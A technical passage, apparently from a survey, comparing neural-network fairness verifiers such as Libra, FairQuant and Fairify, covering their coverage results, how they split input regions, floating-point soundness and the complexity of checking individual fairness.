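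No method was always best. On the 12-ReLU network, DeepPoly covered 66.39%, less than plain interval arithmetic. Mazzucato and Urban suggest that DeepPoly and Neurify do worse than the symbolic method on small networks because their linear lower bounds can go below zero. Width also seems to increase running time more than depth does, since the network with nine narrow layers took a sixth as long as the one with four wider layers.

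They then varied the budget on the 20-ReLU network, again with the combined method.

| L | U | Input space analyzed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 59.20% | 1 min 58 s |
| 0.5 | 5 | 68.23% | 8 min 16 s |
| 0.25 | 3 | 87.04% | 7 min 12 s |
| 0.25 | 5 | 95.48% | 21 min 58 s |

Allowing two more open ReLUs than in the first row adds 9 percentage points of coverage. Halving the minimum region width instead adds 28 points and takes slightly less time.

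Libra adjusted its limits automatically to cover the entire input space. It started with the strictest setting and relaxed the limits only when a region exceeded them, alternately raising U by one and halving L, until it reached U = 6 and L = 1/64. The full analysis took 6 hours 43 minutes on four processors and 1 hour 12 minutes on 64 virtual ones. It found bias in roughly 5.4% of the input space and certified the rest.

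Mazzucato and Urban also tried starting at U = 6 and L = 1/64, but stopped the run after six days without a result. It probably took so long because, with these settings, Libra sends every region with up to six open ReLUs straight to the slow backward pass, even when a quick cut would have closed some of them.

Libra covered 95% of the input space of a network with 20 hidden units in 22 minutes, which may be enough for a user who can accept a few excluded regions. Kim and colleagues write that Libra needs several hours for this network, even with several processors, which is true of complete coverage on four or eight processors.

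### FairQuant's five verdicts

FairQuant, the tool by Kim and colleagues, has no exact second pass. It relies on bounds alone and cuts a region whenever they are inconclusive. For each region, it computes symbolic bounds twice, once with the protected attribute set to each of its two values. It then compares the results with the threshold. For the hiring network, the five possibilities are:

- Both lower limits are above zero. Everyone gets the job, so the region is fair.
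- Both upper limits are below zero. Nobody gets the job, so the region is fair.
- The women's lower limit is above zero and the men's upper limit is below it. Every pair in the region is a violation, so the region is unfair.
- The women's upper limit is below zero and the men's lower limit is above it. The region is again unfair throughout.
- In any other case, the region is undecided.

If the protected attribute has three values, FairQuant computes three sets of bounds and requires all of them to lie on the same side.

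"Unfair" is therefore a much stronger verdict than Fairify's SAT. FairQuant adds each fair region's size to a certified share of the domain and each unfair region's size to a falsified share. The undecided share is the remainder, which starts at 100%.

On the whole domain of the hiring network, the bounds are −0.20 to 2.64 for women and −0.80 to 2.37 for men. Both ranges include zero, so FairQuant has to choose an attribute to split. It multiplies the width of each attribute's range by the gradient, which is how much the output changes when the attribute rises by one.

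An extra point on the interview raises the output by 0.4 if h₂ is off and by 0.6 if it is on. Since h₂ could be either, FairQuant works backwards through the network to bound the gradient between 0.4 and 0.6. It does this for each group and averages the results, which are identical here. For experience, the gradient lies between −0.16 and 0.24. FairQuant then multiplies the upper bound for each input by the width of that input's range, which gives 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for the interview score and 0.24 × 5 = 1.2 for experience. The interview score has the larger product, so FairQuant splits the scores in the middle, into 1–3 and 4–5.

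The table shows the first two cuts. The verdicts and shares come from Kim and colleagues, and the bounds come from applying their relaxation to each region.

| Region | Women's bounds | Men's bounds | Verdict | Certified so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole domain | −0.20 to 2.64 | −0.80 to 2.37 | undecided | 0% |
| Scores 4–5 | 1.49 to 2.65 | 1.00 to 2.36 | fair | 40% |
| Scores 1–3 | −0.20 to 1.65 | −0.80 to 1.20 | undecided | 40% |
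| Score 3 | 1.00 to 1.62 | 0.40 to 1.20 | fair | 60% |
| Scores 1–2 | −0.20 to 1.13 | −0.80 to 0.60 | undecided | 60% |

Scores 4–5 cover 12 of the 30 pairs (40%), and a score of 3 covers another six. Neither region had to be split by experience, though the fixed grid in the previous section split the high scorers that way.

Unlike this worked example, the published pseudo-code measures a region by multiplying the widths of its ranges. Scores 4–5 would then make up only a quarter of the domain, because that range is 1 wide and the full range is 4 wide. For attributes that take whole numbers, counting the possible values gives the right share.

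Kim and colleagues end the example after two cuts. Continuing down to single pairs brings the certified share to 80% (24 pairs) and the falsified share to 17% (five pairs). The remaining pair, two applicants with a score of 1 and no experience, violates fairness but stays undecided however long the search runs, because the man's output is exactly zero and the printed conditions require limits strictly above or strictly below zero. The method is still sound, since it never counts an undecided pair as fair.

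### Regions that can only be split

Some regions are undecided because their bounds are looser than necessary, but the region for scores 1–2 would remain undecided even with perfect bounds. It contains six fair pairs and six violating ones. Perfect bounds would be −0.20 to 1.04 for the women's outputs and −0.80 to 0.60 for the men's.

The same holds for any region that contains both violating and fair pairs. A violating pair has one person on each side of the threshold, so the two sets of bounds cannot both lie on the same side, and the region cannot be declared "fair". It cannot be declared "unfair" either, because a fair pair has both people on the same side, which means the bounds cannot lie on opposite sides. A better relaxation would not change this, so the region has to be split until each piece contains only one kind of pair.

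Some fair regions have the same problem. Suppose a network ignores sex and approves anyone with an income above $50,000. A region with incomes from $49,000 to $51,000 contains no violating pair, but the output bounds for women and for men both allow either decision. FairQuant cannot certify this region, because it labels a region "fair" only if everyone in it gets the same decision. Libra's backward pass could certify it, because it checks whether the same income leads to different decisions, and so could an exact solver with two copies of the network. FairQuant gives up this ability for the sake of speed, and when incomes can take any value, a thin undecided layer normally remains around $50,000.

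FairQuant requires everyone within a region to get the same label, but different regions can have different labels. A robustness verifier given the whole domain would require the same label for everyone. Holding sex fixed in each calculation also tends to tighten the bounds.

Since cutting could go on indefinitely, FairQuant has two depth limits. The first is 15 cuts, when a region covers about 1/32,768 of the domain. From then on, FairQuant tests up to ten random people in each undecided region together with their counterparts. If it finds a violating pair, it records the pair and stops cutting that region, leaving everyone in it undecided. Otherwise it keeps cutting until the second limit of 20 cuts, when a region covers about a millionth of the domain. Kim and colleagues used these limits for every network and say that higher ones would improve the results.

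### Results on 32 networks

Kim and colleagues compared FairQuant with Fairify on 32 networks. They took 25 from Fairify's benchmark and trained the other seven, which had up to 10,000 hidden units, on COMPAS. For COMPAS, they coded race, the protected attribute, as white or non-white. Each tool had 30 minutes per network on a computer with two processors and 4 GB of memory.

| Dataset | Networks | Networks where Fairify found a violation | Fairify's certified share | FairQuant's certified share | FairQuant's time |
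|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 8 | 8 | 0.98–77.25% | 83.65–96.44% | 0.4–71 s |
| German Credit | 5 | 4 | 0–99.00% | 32.67–99.80% | 0.3–32 s |
| Adult | 12 | 7 | 0–0.64% | 19.12–91.13% | 0.9 s–8 min |
| COMPAS | 7 | 1 | 0–80.00% | 97.27–98.23% | 0.01–101 s |

FairQuant found violating pairs in all 32 networks, while Fairify found them in 20. FairQuant finished 27 networks in under a minute each and took at most about eight minutes on the others. Fairify finished early on five networks and either reached its half-hour limit or ran out of memory on the rest. FairQuant also certified a larger share of the domain for every network; Fairify certified less than 1% for 22 of them.

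The difference comes largely from how many regions each tool can check. On the Adult network AC4, FairQuant found violating pairs in 61,324 separate regions within eight minutes. Fairify's original run on the same network, with race as the protected attribute, tried only eight regions in half an hour. Checking a region with bounds takes so little computation that FairQuant can divide the domain far more finely.

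The COMPAS results are less impressive than the size of the networks suggests, because the input domain is small. FairQuant reported 11 to 17 violating pairs in each network and falsified 1.76% to 2.72% of the domain. Each pair therefore accounts for 0.16% of the domain, so there are only about 624 pairs. One could determine whether even the largest network is fair by running it on all 1,248 possible inputs. The results show that FairQuant can propagate bounds through 10,000 hidden units and decide whether each pair is fair, but they are little evidence of how well it searches a large domain, which the other three datasets test better.

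On those three datasets, FairQuant found violating pairs in all 25 networks, but the falsified share was zero for each because it never found a region in which every pair was a violation. The stopping rule contributes to this, because finding a single violating pair at depth 15 or beyond ends the cutting that might have isolated the others. The reported shares are a guarantee about fair treatment, but they do not measure how common unfair treatment is.

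The evaluation does not include Libra or DeepGemini. A rough comparison with Libra is possible because the Adult networks AC8 to AC12 have the same numbers of layers and hidden units as the five networks in Mazzucato and Urban's study, and both studies use sex as the protected attribute. They may be the same networks. On the network with 20 hidden units, FairQuant certified 87.65% of the domain in five seconds. Libra took more than an hour, even with 64 virtual processors, but it analyzed the whole domain and found about 95% of it fair. If the networks are the same, FairQuant left undecided about 7% of the domain that a slower, exact analysis could certify.

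It is also hard to tell which of FairQuant's ideas matter most. FairQuant uses bounds instead of Fairify's solver, cuts on demand instead of in advance, and runs on fast matrix code written in C. Kim and colleagues did not test these changes separately, for instance by running their bounds on Fairify's grid. They also did not compare their rule for choosing an attribute with a random choice, which Xie and colleagues could not consistently beat in DeepGemini.

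### Extensions to other models and properties

FairQuant and DeepGemini both use counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which starts with a coarse approximation and refines it wherever the result is inconclusive. In *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025) made this scheme independent of model type to apply it to tree ensembles, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. They found that it scaled poorly and gave only lower bounds, so they developed a different method for trees and tested it on five datasets.

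*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) applies bounding and splitting to relational properties, which, like individual fairness, compare several runs of a network. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) examines the training data instead of the input space. Its method changes a few possibly biased training labels to test whether the network's prediction for a particular person depends on them.

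FairQuant also gives only lower bounds, the limitation that Zhao and colleagues identified. For the Adult network AC5, the certified share is 19.12% and the falsified share is zero, so the true share of people whom the network treats fairly could be 20% or 99%.

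## When the check gives no definite answer

Every tool described so far can stop without an answer, even though individual fairness is decidable in principle for ReLU networks. The units in two copies of a network have a finite number of on-off combinations, and a solver can settle each one. An inconclusive result therefore comes from the method, the computer or the time allowed, and the remedy depends on which one caused it.

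### Why tools stop early

The most familiar cause of an indefinite answer is a time limit. On the Adult network AC11, Fairify's solver had 100 seconds for each region and used 100.13 seconds on average, so practically every query ran out of time. When Biswas and Rajan doubled the limit, the average rose to 200.23 seconds. Neither figure shows how much longer the solver would have needed to finish.

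Fairify can also run out of memory. When Kim and colleagues ran it on a computer with 4 GB of memory, it ran out during pruning on COMPAS networks with 4,000 and 10,000 hidden units, before checking any regions. On a network with 2,000 hidden units, pruning took up the whole half hour. This happened even though each of these networks has only about 624 possible pairs to check.

Some tools give no definite answer because their output bounds are too loose. In the hiring network, everyone with an interview score of 3 gets the job, with outputs from 1.00 to 1.48 for women and from 0.40 to 1.20 for men. Interval arithmetic gives wider ranges, from −0.2 to 2.4 for women and from −0.8 to 2.4 for men, so it can't rule out that someone is rejected. FairQuant's symbolic bounds are tight enough to show immediately that everyone in this region is hired. Extra time would help a tool that relies on the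 looser bounds only if it used that time to split the region into smaller pieces.

FairQuant can stop before its time limit because it divides each region only to a fixed depth. On the Adult network AC5, it finished after four minutes of a 30-minute limit, with 80.87% of the domain undecided.

Many of these undecided regions contain both fair and unfair pairs. On AC5, FairQuant found a violating pair in each of 71,012 regions but recorded the regions as undecided because it had not shown that every pair in them was a violation. We don't know how many of the other pairs in these regions are violations.

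Path-by-path searches such as PyFair's are inconclusive when they leave paths unexplored. Huang and colleagues ran PyFair on a version of GC5 that ignores age. PyFair's first pass through the network produced 248 conditions to follow up, but the solver answered only three queries in half an hour. On the ordinary GC4, with age and sex both protected, the solver answered 2,091 queries without finding a violating pair. Yet Fairify had already found violations in GC4 between people who differ only in sex, which also count as violations in PyFair's search.

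### The same region, different verdicts

Verdicts from two tools can mean different things even when both tools finish. The table shows the results of applying Fairify's and FairQuant's rules to three regions of the hiring network.

| Region | Pairs it contains | Fairify | FairQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 4–5 | 12 fair | UNSAT | fair |
| Score 1, one to three years | 3 violating | SAT | unfair |
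| Scores 1–2 | 6 fair, 6 violating | SAT | undecided |

Fairify reports a region as SAT if it contains even one violating pair, whereas FairQuant calls a region unfair only if every pair in it is a violation. The tools can also differ on a region with no violations, because FairQuant leaves the region undecided if both decisions occur in it, while an exact solver can return UNSAT.

In PyFair's records, a solver answer of SAT means only that some input follows the path in question. PyFair then has to run the network on that input to see whether the two labels differ. Of the 2,091 answers on GC4, 258 were SAT.

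The German Credit network GC3 shows how much these definitions matter. With age as the protected attribute, Fairify divided the domain into 201 regions and returned 194 SAT, 6 UNSAT and 1 unknown. Kim and colleagues converted these results into percentages by counting regions. The six UNSAT regions give a certified share of 2.98%. The falsified share is practically zero, because each SAT result establishes only one violating pair out of trillions, so the remaining 97.02% is undecided.

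FairQuant certified 58.44% of the same domain as fair, which is compatible with Fairify's result. If the regions are equal in size, the seven that are not SAT cover about 3.5% of the domain, so at least 55% of the domain must be fair and lie inside regions that Fairify marked SAT. That is more than half of the space in those regions. Fairify cannot count it because it does not divide a region further after finding a violation.

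The first SAT result is enough for a lender who only wants to know whether GC3 ever discriminates by age. The percentages measure how much of the domain is free of discrimination, and FairQuant found that at least 58.44% of it is. It also found violations in 25,963 regions, but Kim and colleagues do not report the combined size of those regions. A reader therefore cannot tell how much of the undecided 41.55% lies in them and how much FairQuant failed to settle.

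### One network, five searches

GC5 has 124 hidden units in five layers, and it resisted most of the tools.

| Tool | Protected attribute | Extent of the search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairify, original run | sex | 12 of 201 regions | 3 UNSAT, 9 unknown |
| Fairify, run by Kim and colleagues | age | 30 minutes | no violation found, 0% certified |
| PyCT | sex | 1,443 applicants, nearly 17 hours | no violation found |
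| PyFair | age and sex | 111 solver answers | out of time |
| FairQuant | age | 1.24 seconds | 9 violating pairs, 99.80% certified |

The last row settles the question that the other tools left open, but only for age. FairQuant's nine pairs show that GC5 can treat two people differently because of their recorded age. If both studies coded age the same way, PyFair also had violations to find, since a pair that differs only in age counts as a violation when age and sex are both protected. The question is still open for sex, because none of these searches found a violating pair that differs only in sex or proved that no such pair exists.

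The nine pairs also account for only a small part of the undecided 0.19%. Under FairQuant's stopping rule, nine regions with known violations cover less than 0.03% of the domain. The rest must be regions that reached the final depth limit with neither a proof nor a known violation.

GC5 may treat older and younger people alike largely because it gives nearly everyone the same label, which could explain the high certified share. In the German Credit data, 70% of the borrowers are good risks, so a network that labeled everyone a good risk would be right about 70% of the time. GC5 is right 69.33% of the time.

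### What a percentage counts

FairQuant measures its certified share as a volume, which gives equal weight to every combination of values, however rare it is among real people.

Suppose two firms use the hiring network, which treats 24 of the 30 possible pairs (80%) fairly. Both would receive the same certificate, even though the network treats a different share of each firm's applicants fairly. The first firm recruits new graduates. Of its 100 applicants, 60 have a score of 1 and no more than three years of experience, and the other 40 have a score of at least 3. All 60 would get the opposite decision if their recorded sex changed, so the network treats only 40% of the firm's applicants fairly. The second firm interviews only people who have passed a test. They all score at least 3, and the network treats all of them fairly.

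The percentage also depends on the ranges chosen for the attributes. If interview scores ran from 1 to 10 instead of 1 to 5, the network would have 60 possible pairs but still only six violations, because everyone with a score above 5 gets the job. The percentage of fair pairs would rise from 80% to 90%, although no decision had changed. Biswas and Rajan take their ranges from the training data, so a single unusual record can widen the domain and change the percentage.

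Many inputs in the domain describe people who could not exist, as the mismatched education entries in the AC3 pair suggested. Adult has 16 education levels recorded in two columns, which allow 256 combinations, but only 16 of these are consistent. If the domain allows all 256, at least 15/16 of its inputs have contradictory entries. A proof of fairness for the whole domain still covers every real person, but a certified share of 60% could in theory consist entirely of impossible people.

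The Bank Marketing networks illustrate the difference between possible and actual people. Huang and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 records from the dataset, changed the protected attribute at random and counted how often the label changed. With age protected, the rate was 0% for BM1 to BM4. FairQuant checked the same four networks for age and found violations in between 1,864 and 5,135 regions of each. Both findings can be right, because violations can exist in the declared domain and still be very rare among the bank's actual clients.

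Other tools report a share of records. *NNV3* (2026) reports a verified fairness of 87% to 89% for two Adult networks when only the sensitive attribute varies. It certifies individual samples one at a time, so this figure is not directly comparable to FairQuant's certified shares for Adult.

The volume is still worth reporting. Calculating it requires no data about applicants, which an auditor may not have and which can go out of date. It covers rare kinds of people whom a sample would miss. It is also a true lower bound on the chosen domain, and it gives a developer who knows that a network is unfair a way to compare it with a retrained version. Kim and colleagues add that the method extends easily to non-uniform populations. A separate distribution for each attribute would account for uncommon values, but it would still give weight to contradictory combinations. Removing those requires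 constraints that link the attributes.

The volume is useful as a guarantee if it comes with the list of ranges and, where possible, a rate measured on real records. It has very little value as an estimate of how often a network discriminates in practice.

### Proofs in exact arithmetic, decisions in floating point

Most verifiers assume that a network calculates with exact real numbers. A lender's network uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so it rounds the result of each operation. Huang and colleagues say that PyFair's proofs do not automatically cover such details. Kim and colleagues argue that FairQuant is sound because it overestimates the range of the network's outputs, but they do not mention rounding in that argument.

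Rounding made one of the hiring network's violating pairs disappear, and it can also create a violation where exact arithmetic has none. Suppose that being recorded as a man affects the output through three hidden units, which add 0.1, add 0.2 and subtract 0.3. These effects cancel in exact arithmetic, but in standard double precision 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 comes to about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷. If an applicant's other attributes put the output at exactly zero, the network rejects the applicant when recorded as a woman and accepts the same applicant when recorded as a man.

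A certificate with a wide margin does not have this weakness. For people with scores of 4 or 5, FairQuant's lower bound on the output is 1.00, and no plausible rounding error in such a small network could push that below zero. The fragile proofs cover regions where outputs come arbitrarily close to the threshold and fairness depends on two calculations agreeing exactly.

Research on robustness gives some idea of how serious the problem is. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified certifier that uses exact arithmetic to certify that no input within a given distance of an image gets a different label. For each of three ordinarily trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates, but only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the distances researchers normally use (at least 0.141), a search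 found no false certificate for any test image. The risk grows as precision falls. When the same networks ran with 16-bit numbers, certificates failed at distances between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³.

That is reassuring about networks from honest developers, but Murray also shows that someone who controls the weights can make the certifier issue false certificates for ordinary images at the usual distances. *No Soundness in the Real World* reaches a similar conclusion about every verifier it tested, and finds that the order of operations matters as well as their precision. An auditor who receives a network from the company under investigation has reason to worry about this.

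Murray's remedy is to calculate how far rounding can move the outputs and to require a margin larger than that. This removed few certificates on most of the networks tested. A fairness verifier that uses output bounds could apply the same idea by requiring both groups' outputs to clear the threshold by more than the largest possible rounding error.

One could instead verify the program code that runs the network, including its rounding, so that any proof applies to the network as it actually runs. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tried this with eight general software verifiers on 912 examples, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% of the examples, a wrong one for 3% and none for the rest, so at present this approach usually fails to produce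 a proof.

Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests them on networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and it exposed bugs in three well-established tools: α-β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. In the 2026 verification competition, Ladner and colleagues counted incorrect results or missing counterexamples for 8 of the 13 tools. α-β-CROWN had one such case and 3,164 solved problems, NeuralSAT had 94 and 2,637, and Agate, an early version of an unfinished tool, had 955 and 254. These counts combine false proofs with violations reported without valid evidence, so they overstate the number of false proofs. The organizers eventually want to require a proof with every UNSAT result, so that others can check the result without trusting the solver.

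The competition's organizers also describe a case that better solvers would not resolve. When a counterexample lies extremely close to the threshold, whether it is valid can depend on how a particular computer runs the network. The network is either fair or unfair in exact arithmetic, but the answer for the deployed network may depend on which machine runs it. The competition fixes the software and hardware to make its own rulings reproducible, but the organizers acknowledge that this cannot give a verdict that holds for every implementation.

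### Reading an undecided region

A sound verifier never certifies a region that contains a violating pair, so all the violations are in the part of the domain it has not certified. It is therefore a mistake to treat the undecided part as probably fair, even when a tool has certified 99% of the domain. After FairQuant's first two cuts in the hiring network, 60% of the domain is certified and 40% is undecided. Violations make up 20% of all pairs in the domain, but 50% of the pairs in the undecided part.

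An undecided region is not evidence of discrimination. *Correct-By-Construction* notes that passing a sound verifier is sufficient for fairness but not necessary. FairQuant and PyFair can both fail to give a complete answer even for a network that ignores sex entirely.

The reason the tool stopped determines what a user can conclude. If it found a violating pair in the region, the network is unfair on the declared domain, but the user still needs to check that the two people could exist and that the deployed network also gives them different labels. If the tool ran out of time or memory, the user can conclude nothing about the region, though a longer run, smaller regions or a different tool may give a definite answer. If the bounds were inconclusive at the depth limit, the user can split the region further or pass it to an exact solver.

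If a real applicant falls in an undecided region, the lender can test that applicant without resolving the whole region. The lender runs the network on the application twice, once with each recorded sex, and sees whether the decision changes. This shows whether recorded sex affects the decision for this applicant, but it proves nothing about anyone else in the region.

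## Why the cost grows

A verifier's work can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, so it may still not produce an answer when given more time. Complexity theory makes it very unlikely that any method can avoid this growth on every network. But it offers little information about the networks people actually train, so measured results matter too.

### Fairness is as hard as reachability

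The reachability problem is to decide whether a network can produce an output above zero anywhere in its domain. It is NP-complete for ReLU networks, a result Katz and colleagues published in 2017. In 2021, Sälzer and Lange repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer.

A problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here the evidence is an input x with N(x) > 0. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers believe none exists.

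The search is hard because a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which every clause in a list, such as "A or B or not C", must be made true at once. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a short construction. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and each clause becomes four hidden units. Three of them, one for each variable in the clause, compute max(0, v − 1/2), where v is the variable's input (or 1 minus the input, if the clause has "not" before the variable), and have output weight 2/3. The fourth computes max(0, (average of the three v's) − 1/3) and has output weight −1.

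| True parts of the clause | First three units add | Fourth unit subtracts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

With m clauses, the output can reach m/3 if some assignment makes them all true, and otherwise is at most (m − 1)/3. Allowing inputs strictly between 0 and 1 does not raise the maximum, since rounding each one to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. Subtracting m/3 − 1/6 from the output gives a network whose output can be positive exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

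It is a short step from reachability to fairness. Take any network N, add a protected attribute s that is 0 or 1, and let the new network output min(s, N(x)), with a positive label if this is above zero. When s is 0, the output is never above zero. When s is 1, it is above zero exactly when N(x) is. Two people with the same x therefore get different labels exactly when N(x) > 0, so a violating pair exists if and only if N can be positive. The new network needs only a few extra ReLUs, because

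min(s, N) = max(0, N) − max(0, −N) − max(0, N − s).

A fast, complete fairness verifier could therefore be used to solve reachability and every other problem in NP quickly. Conversely, the two-copy construction reduces fairness checking to reachability, so finding a violating pair is NP-complete.

This describes the worst case. Vidal and Ferry stress that NP-hard problems are not necessarily intractable in practice, and report that mixed-integer solvers have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. That helps a great deal when a solver can skip most cases, but if it has to try them all, a millionfold speed-up lets it handle only about 20 more ReLUs in the same time, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

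Soltanalian shows, under a standard assumption, that verification can remain hard even when a network's weights are not set exactly. If random noise of about 0.0005 is added to every weight and bias, no exact verifier can be fast on average over the noise for every starting network. The proof uses logic puzzles in which either all the clauses can be true together or at least a tenth must fail. The gap between these two cases grows with the number of clauses, and with 64 or more clauses the noise changes the answer less than 0.04% of the time. The theorem concerns reachability and networks built to be hard, and Soltanalian says it does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

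### Finding a violation and ruling one out

A search for a violating pair can stop at the first one, whereas a proof of fairness has to account for every pair. If one pair in a million violates fairness, random testing will find a violation after about a million tries on average, which takes seconds on a small network. If no pair does, random testing never finishes. Similarly, a solver that splits cases may reach a violation after following a few branches, but it has to close every branch to return UNSAT.

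The 2026 verification competition shows how large the difference can be. One entrant, SuperSimple, was a deliberately basic tool. It follows the network's gradients towards a violation and, if that fails, computes output bounds once, without splitting anything. Ladner and colleagues report these totals for the main track:

| | Violations found | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 |
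| α-β-CROWN, the winner | 1,182 | 1,982 |

The basic tool found 85% as many violations as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Sophisticated verifiers therefore help mainly by proving that no violation exists.

A single pair of inputs is enough to show a violation, however large the network is, but a proof of fairness may be a list of cases too long to store. When violations are rare, though, finding one takes a search almost as exhaustive as a proof. On the German Credit network GC4, for example, PyCT made 15,000 solver queries and missed violations that Fairify found.

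### Open ReLUs

Search time depends heavily on the number of open ReLUs (also called unstable neurons), which can switch on or off within a region. With n of them, a region has up to 2ⁿ on-off combinations, and a second copy of the network raises this to 2²ⁿ. If a solver needed a millisecond for each combination, going through them all with 20 open ReLUs would take 17 minutes for one copy and 35 years for two.

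The true number is lower because the two people share all their unprotected attributes. Changing recorded sex from 0 to 1 changes a first-layer unit's sum by the unit's weight on sex, which is the same for everyone. If that weight is positive, the unit can't be on for a woman and off for the matching man. This leaves three combinations per unit instead of four, as in the hiring network. For a network with one hidden layer, the estimate falls from 35 years to 40 days.

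Many of the remaining combinations do not match any input either. *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) presents the first version of Libra, which was built around this observation and so runs its forward pass before the exact analysis.

### Attributes

How many combinations can occur depends on the number of attributes. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off along a flat boundary, which is a line if there are two attributes and a plane if there are three. Together, the boundaries cut the domain into pieces, and the network follows a single linear formula on each one. A standard formula from geometry gives the largest possible number of pieces for 100 hidden units:

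| Attributes | Largest possible number of pieces |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5,051 |
| 6 | 1.3 billion |
| 13 | 8.3 quadrillion |

All three numbers are far below 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰, but they grow quickly. A network with d attributes and h hidden layers of n units each has at most on the order of n^(hd) pieces, and a simple method can examine them one by one. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that this method is essentially optimal, assuming that 3-SAT takes exponential time. Another algorithm may still be much faster on particular networks, but under that assumption none can remove the number of attributes from the exponent in general.

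A fixed grid has a similar problem, because the number of regions is the product of the number of slices for each attribute. Fairify's grid for Adult has 16,000 regions. If the solver used its full 100 seconds on each, the run would take 18.5 days. If every region also needed a second full attempt after heuristic pruning, the run would take 37 days. Fairify keeps the grid this small by not splitting attributes with narrow ranges. The next table shows what would happen if it split every unprotected attribute, again at 100 seconds per region.

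| Dataset | Unprotected attributes | Each cut in two | Each cut in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 5 | 32 regions, 53 minutes | 1,024 regions, 28 hours |
| Adult | 12 | 4,096 regions, 4.7 days | 16.8 million regions, 53 years |
| German Credit | 19 | 524,288 regions, 1.7 years | 275 billion regions, 870,000 years |

Some attributes have only two values and could not be cut into four. Splitting on demand avoids most of these regions, but their number still grows. FairQuant stops after 20 cuts, which works out to four per unprotected attribute on COMPAS but fewer than two on Adult.

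### Testing everyone on a graphics processor

An alternative is to run the network on every possible person. At a million tests per second, this would take nearly fourteen years for German Credit's 435 trillion possible people, but a modern graphics processor can run tests much faster when the network is small.

The German Credit network GC1 has 20 inputs, 50 hidden units and one output, so running it once takes about 1,050 multiplications and as many additions. A processor that sustained 10 trillion operations per second, well below the peak of current data-center chips, could test 4.8 billion applicants per second if it generated them itself instead of waiting for data. It would finish all 435 trillion in about 25 hours.

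For a network as small as GC1, brute force is a serious option if someone can wait a day. It would give the exact share of fairly treated applicants, including the effects of rounding, as long as the lender's system does its arithmetic the same way as the check. FairQuant took under ten seconds on GC1 but left 67% of the domain undecided.

Adding one attribute with 100 values would raise the calculation time to three and a half months, and an attribute that can take any real value would rule the method out. The time grows only in proportion to the number of weights in the network, but with ten hidden layers of 1,000 units each, the same calculation would still take about 25 years.

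### Depth

Output bounds loosen from layer to layer because each layer starts from the previous layer's errors. For example, two units hold values a and b, which can each vary by 1. The next layer computes a + b and a − b, and the layer after that computes half the sum and half the difference of those results, which gives back a and b, with constants chosen to keep every ReLU on. Interval arithmetic treats a + b and a − b as independent, so its bounds now allow a to vary by 2. The interval's width doubles every two layers, so it is 32 times too wide after ten layers and 1,024 times after twenty.

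Symbolic bounds are exact here because they keep the formulas, so the terms cancel, but they become loose at open ReLUs. If a ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 1, the relaxation allows an output of 0.5 at an input of 0, where the true output is 0. The next layer multiplies this error by its weights, and the wider ranges can make ReLUs there look open when they are always on or always off.

In theory, depth also makes the problem harder. Froese and colleagues show that reachability is NP-hard even for a network with a single real-valued input, if the number of layers can grow without limit. Judging by Libra's running times, width can matter more in practice.

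### Values of the protected attribute

A protected attribute with k values has k(k − 1)/2 pairs of values to compare. Two codes for sex give one pair, five codes for race give 10, and ages from 17 to 90 give 2,701. If all three attributes may change together, they have 740 combinations of values, which form 273,430 pairs.

A verifier doesn't need all of these comparisons, however. If the label at every other age always matches the label at 17, then all the labels match each other, so 73 comparisons are enough for age. Certificates for separate attributes can be combined, so sex, race and age together require 1 + 4 + 73 = 78 comparisons, with the other two attributes free to vary in each one. The number of comparisons in a proof therefore grows only in proportion to the number of values. The number of output bounds grows the same way, and FairQuant would need 74 sets of them for age in single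 years.

Of these factors, the number of values the protected attribute can take therefore adds the least work, unless the attribute can take any real value. The solver then can't go through the values one by one and has to let the attribute vary freely in both copies of the network.

### Are large networks the problem?

Larger networks were not always harder for FairQuant to verify. It left 80.87% of the domain undecided for AC5, which has 128 hidden units, but left nothing undecided for compas-7, which has 10,000 and is the largest network in the study by Kim and colleagues.

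| Network | Attributes | Hidden layers | Hidden units | Time | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| compas-1 | 6 | 2 | 24 | 0.01 s | 0% |
| compas-7 | 6 | 10 | 10,000 | 101 s | 0% |
| AC1 | 13 | 2 | 24 | 3 s | 9.31% |
| AC6 | 13 | 2 | 24 | 10 s | 41.17% |
| AC5 | 13 | 2 | 128 | 4 min | 80.87% |
| BM7 | 16 | 2 | 128 | 12 s | 16.34% |
| GC1 | 20 | 1 | 50 | 10 s | 67.33% |
| GC2 | 20 | 1 | 100 | 32 s | 57.79% |

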